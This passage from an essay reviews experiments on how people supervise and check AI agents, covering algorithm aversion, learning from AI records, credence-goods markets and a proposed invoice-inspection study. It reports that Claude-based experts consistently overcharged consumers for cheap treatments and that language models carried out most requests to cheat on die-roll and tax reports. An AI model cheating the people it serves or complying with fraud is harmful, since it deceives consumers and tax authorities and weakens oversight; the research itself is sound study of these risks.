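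The supervisor's belief is wrong by only one percentage point. A survey in which people rate their trust in AI from 1 to 5 could hardly detect an error that small. The games are not much better at detecting it, because the partners in them fail far more often. Even the most reliable trustees in Tan and colleagues' experiment kept the money a quarter of the time.

A low rate of checking doesn't prove that people trust an agent too much. Suppose an agent's faults cause an expected loss of $20, and a check costs $15 but catches only 70% of them. The check would prevent an expected loss of $14, so a well-informed supervisor would skip it.

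A careful supervisor could also reach the wrong belief by chance. Suppose they start with the correct estimate of 2% and give it as much weight as if they had seen two faults in 100 payments. After n more payments without a fault, their estimate is 2/(100 + n), which falls below 1.5% when n reaches 34. The chance of 34 payments in a row without a fault is 0.98³⁴, or about 50%, so about half of such supervisors would stop checking after 34 payments. If only a check can reveal a fault, they will never find out that they stopped too soon.

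### Expecting too much of a language model

Supervisors may also overestimate the agent at first. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing game, the students who chose zero greatly overestimated ChatGPT and Claude. Expectations seem to have varied widely, since half of the students chose a lower number against the models than against other students, by 18 points on average, and 38% chose a higher one, by about 7 points.

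The students didn't see the models' explanations, and seeing them might not have helped. ChatGPT justified its choice by referring to the "centipede game", which is a different game. A student who had never studied game theory probably wouldn't have noticed the mistake. If fluent explanations make people more confident but don't help them find mistakes, they will lower people's estimate of p without changing its true value.

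If people who reason well were especially likely to overestimate the models, skilled supervisors would be no safer than others. Barak and Costa-Gomes report that strong strategic reasoners chose zero more often than other students, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066) and their counts are inconsistent. By one count, four of the 11 students who chose zero against the models were strong reasoners, and by another at least six were.

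### Anger and forgiveness

In the games, people were often less angry when a machine cost them money than when a person did. When they chatted before every round, more of them seemed to cooperate with an AI regardless of what it did. Both findings might suggest that people will check AI agents less than they check human workers.

Anger matters to the checking decision only if catching a fault is satisfying in itself. If that satisfaction is worth v dollars, checking pays when

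p(L + v) > c.

A supervisor who believes p is 1% would need to value it at more than $500 for checking to be worthwhile. If they believe p is 1.4%, about $72 is enough. Weaker anger should therefore reduce checking mainly among people who were already close to indifferent about whether to check.

The evidence on unconditional cooperation is even less informative here, because the AI in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment rarely defected first.

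People in Tan and colleagues' experiment also lowered their expectations less after a loss to an AI than after a loss to a supposed human, but this difference may have little effect on checking. When a supervisor who believes that p is 1% notices a fault, the illustrative learning rates used earlier (0.4 for a human's fault and 0.2 for an AI's) raise their estimate to about 41% for a human and 21% for an AI. If each faultless payment then lowers the estimate by a fifth, it falls below 1.5% after 15 payments by the human or 12 by the AI. The supervisor starts checking again in both cases and continues only three payments longer with the human.

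One result from the games suggests instead that people may check AI more than they check colleagues. Checking a colleague's work could feel insulting, as refusing to trust a stranger may have done in Dunning and colleagues' experiments. If this discomfort is equivalent to $6, checking a colleague costs $21 but saves only $20, while checking an AI still costs $15. A supervisor who knows that both make faults 2% of the time would then check only the AI. The games therefore give reasons to expect both less and more checking of AI, but do not show which reasons are stronger.

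### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

Research on forecasting suggests that people can be unforgiving of machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants chose whether a statistical model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. In the first study, 361 people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither.

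The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. In the first, it would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. This also happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so people weren't only defending their own judgement.

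The model missed the students' true ranking by an average of about 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for participants. Someone who expected a sophisticated model to be nearly always right would have been disappointed.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. However, the model and the humans made different mistakes, and participants started with more confidence in the model. In the study with another person's forecasts, confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86 on a five-point scale among those who saw only the model perform. Confidence in the person fell by a fairly similar amount, from 3.11 to 2.79, among those who saw only the person perform. But among those who saw both perform, confidence fell to 2.87 in the model and only to 2.97 in the person.

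Later research suggests that the kind of mistake matters. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise can recognise. Participants avoided an algorithm more after a blatant mistake than after one that was equally wrong but harder to spot, and the same was true of a language model in a reasoning task. They similarly avoided another person who made a blatant mistake.

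How harshly people judge errors may also depend on what they are used to. Earlier studies found that people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human ones. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) studied 1,199 people to examine how this depends on whether the algorithm or the human is the conventional choice for the task. If convention matters, people may become more tolerant of AI agents' mistakes as the agents become common.

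A person who abandons a good forecasting model loses money, as most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants would have done, while a supervisor who checks an agent's work can keep most of the benefit. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. This suggests that letting users edit or approve an agent's actions could make them rely on it more. That would help if they used this power to catch faults, but it could do harm if having it reassured them and they rarely used it.

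An agent that makes few blatant mistakes but many subtle ones is therefore a particular risk, because its users see little to make them suspicious and may check its work least when checking would be most useful.

### Learning from an AI's record

People seem to learn from an AI's record about as much as from a person's. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) showed 900 people 24 records of eight successes or failures each and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Depending on the group, the records came from an AI's predictions of share prices, people's predictions or rolls of a die. The researchers had collected enough real outcomes to show every group the same records without lying about the source. One randomly chosen answer paid £0.75 if it was correct.

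Participants were 56 percentage points more likely to count on the next outcome when an AI's record contained mostly successes instead of mostly failures. The difference was 61 points for humans and 30 for dice. Herold and colleagues conclude that people react less to an AI's record than to a human's, but their simpler test found no significant difference. The regression that did find one makes the result look more certain than it is, because it lets participants differ in how optimistic they are but not in how strongly they react to a record.

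In the same regression, people were slightly more willing to count on an AI than on a human after seeing mostly failures. Dietvorst and colleagues' conclusion implies the opposite. The results differ perhaps because participants saw only the word "failure" and couldn't tell a narrow miss from an absurd prediction, so no mistake could look blatant.

Participants then learned how many of their own answers had been correct and chose an AI or a human for one last round. Among those who had seen the AI's records, 65% chose the AI after mostly good results and 47% after mostly poor ones. Among those who had seen human records, 25% chose a human after mostly good results and 12% after mostly poor ones. Poor results made people less likely to choose either source, and the difference between the two drops was not significant. But the results were for participants' own answers, so some may have blamed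 themselves rather than the source.

### An expert whose interests differ from the customer's

A car owner often can't tell whether a mechanic's expensive repair was necessary, even after paying for it. Economists call services like this credence goods. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied whether people would buy them from a language model.

In each market, four consumers could approach one of four experts or stay away and receive 1.6 points. Each consumer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and solving it was worth 10 points. A cheap treatment solved only small problems, while an expensive one solved both. Only the expert knew which problem a consumer had. With no further rules, a dishonest expert could give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

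The AI experts ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Erlei had told to earn as much as possible for the person it represented. Consumers knew that a person would receive the AI's earnings. When no rules protected consumers, 66% approached a human expert, but only 44% to 50% approached an AI, depending on the data the AI had received. When experts had to solve the problem, about 78% of consumers approached the expert, whether it was a human or an AI.

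In one version, the AI charged 3 points for the cheap treatment and 5 for the expensive one. An honest expert with these prices would leave a consumer with 6 points on average, and a dishonest one with nothing. A consumer who cares only about average earnings should approach if the chance of honesty, h, satisfies

6h > 1.6, which means h > 27%.

The AI always cheated, so consumers were right to be wary. With no rules, four consumers facing AI experts earned a total of between −0.8 and 3.6 points, compared with 7.4 with human experts and 6.4 if they had all stayed away. The AI and human experts charged different prices, so the label may not be the only reason people approached them at different rates.

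Under another rule, experts had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. An AI that had seen data from human markets then attracted 67% of consumers, about the same share as human experts. Its prices gave it the same profit from either treatment, so it appeared to have no reason to cheat, but it still gave everyone the cheap treatment. Consumers had judged its incentives sensibly but had no way to inspect its work.

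In another experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal, such as maximising their own earnings or the combined earnings of both sides. With no rules, 80% of consumers approached an expert when they could see the chosen goals, compared with 66% when they couldn't. When every AI had to maximise the expert's earnings, showing this to consumers lowered the rate from 70% to 56%. Consumers therefore responded strongly to information about the AI's goal.

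These results suggest that people may rely equally on human and AI agents when somebody guarantees the outcome, but rely less on an AI when its owner could profit at their expense. A guarantee also changes who should check the agent's work. With a 2% fault rate and a $1,000 loss per fault, a user without a guarantee loses $20 on average, so a $15 check is worthwhile. If the provider covers 90% of the loss, the user's average loss falls to $2 and the check is no longer worthwhile for them, while the provider takes on the other $18 and has more reason to check.

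### When the user gains from the fault

The checking calculation assumes that the user loses money when the agent makes a mistake. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which users gained from false reports. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported.

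When people reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to tell a machine exactly what to report for each number, about half when they chose examples to train the machine, and about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The last figure probably exaggerates the dishonesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as honest only 14% of the time. The main results still held when the researchers measured the amount of cheating instead. Nobody set a dial for a human agent, so the experiment can't show whether people would give a human an equally vague goal.

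When people gave written instructions in a study by Köbis and colleagues, they asked human and machine agents to cheat about equally often in the die-roll task. In a task about declaring income for tax, they wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and humans to declare 85%. The agents' compliance differed much more. Humans carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 60% to 95%. The most effective way to stop the models was to end the user's instructions by forbidding the specific kind of cheating. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

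A user who profits from a false report has no financial reason to check for one. An employee who refuses to cheat provides some oversight, which a company loses if it replaces that employee with an obedient agent. Oversight then has to come from someone who does not share in the gain, such as an auditor or a tax authority. Users may still prefer not to delegate such tasks, since 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

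### An experiment with costly inspection

None of these experiments measures how often people inspect an agent's work when inspection takes time or money. Players in the games know the payoffs, usually see the outcome soon afterwards and risk only a few dollars. A company may not know what a fault would cost, and may discover it months later or never. Workplaces also have procedures that the games lack. Yasseri and colleagues point out that these can give a machine's output authority, so an employee might approve it out of routine, whatever they think of the machine.

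An experiment could add inspection while keeping the games' control over money and information. Each participant would receive $40 and be responsible for 100 invoices that somebody else had processed. Two of the invoices would contain a fault, but participants wouldn't know how many there were. Each missed fault would cost them $10, and each inspection would cost 15 cents. Participants would finish with $20 if they inspected nothing and $25 if they inspected everything. The expected loss would be 20 cents per uninspected invoice, and the amounts would have the same proportions as those in the earlier example.

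The researchers would tell half the participants that an AI had processed the invoices and the other half that a person had. To keep both labels true, they could have people and an AI process the same large set of invoices, then use only those that both got right or on which both made the same mistake. Herold and colleagues matched their records in a similar way. If participants' inspection rates had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, about 140 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points.

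Participants would also estimate the number of faults from time to time and earn a bonus for accuracy. If they inspected the AI less and expected fewer faults from it, overconfidence would be the likely reason. If they expected as many faults from the AI as from the person but inspected the person less, they might be reluctant to insult the person. The researchers could test this by telling some participants that the person would never find out about the inspections.

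The experiment should also vary what participants learn. Some would hear about every fault immediately, as in most of the games, while others would learn only of the faults they found by inspecting and see their losses at the end. Some participants would face blatant faults, such as a payment of ten times the correct amount, and others would face subtle ones. If Müller-Trede and colleagues are right, a blatant fault should increase inspection more than a subtle one, whoever made it. If people are especially unforgiving of algorithms, the increase should be larger for the AI.

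A final set of invoices could test whether inspection habits formed with the AI carry over to a person. Participants who had worked with the AI would switch to a person's invoices, and the researchers could see whether they inspected that person less than participants who had worked with a person throughout. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023) that included a similar final stage. Pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles with automated assistance, and some effects on how the drivers treated each other became clear only because the researchers kept observing after switching the assistance off.

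A company could run a similar test with a real agent by adding harmless faults to the agent's work and recording which actions employees open before approving them. The company would know the true fault rate and could compare it with the rate employees believed and how often they checked.
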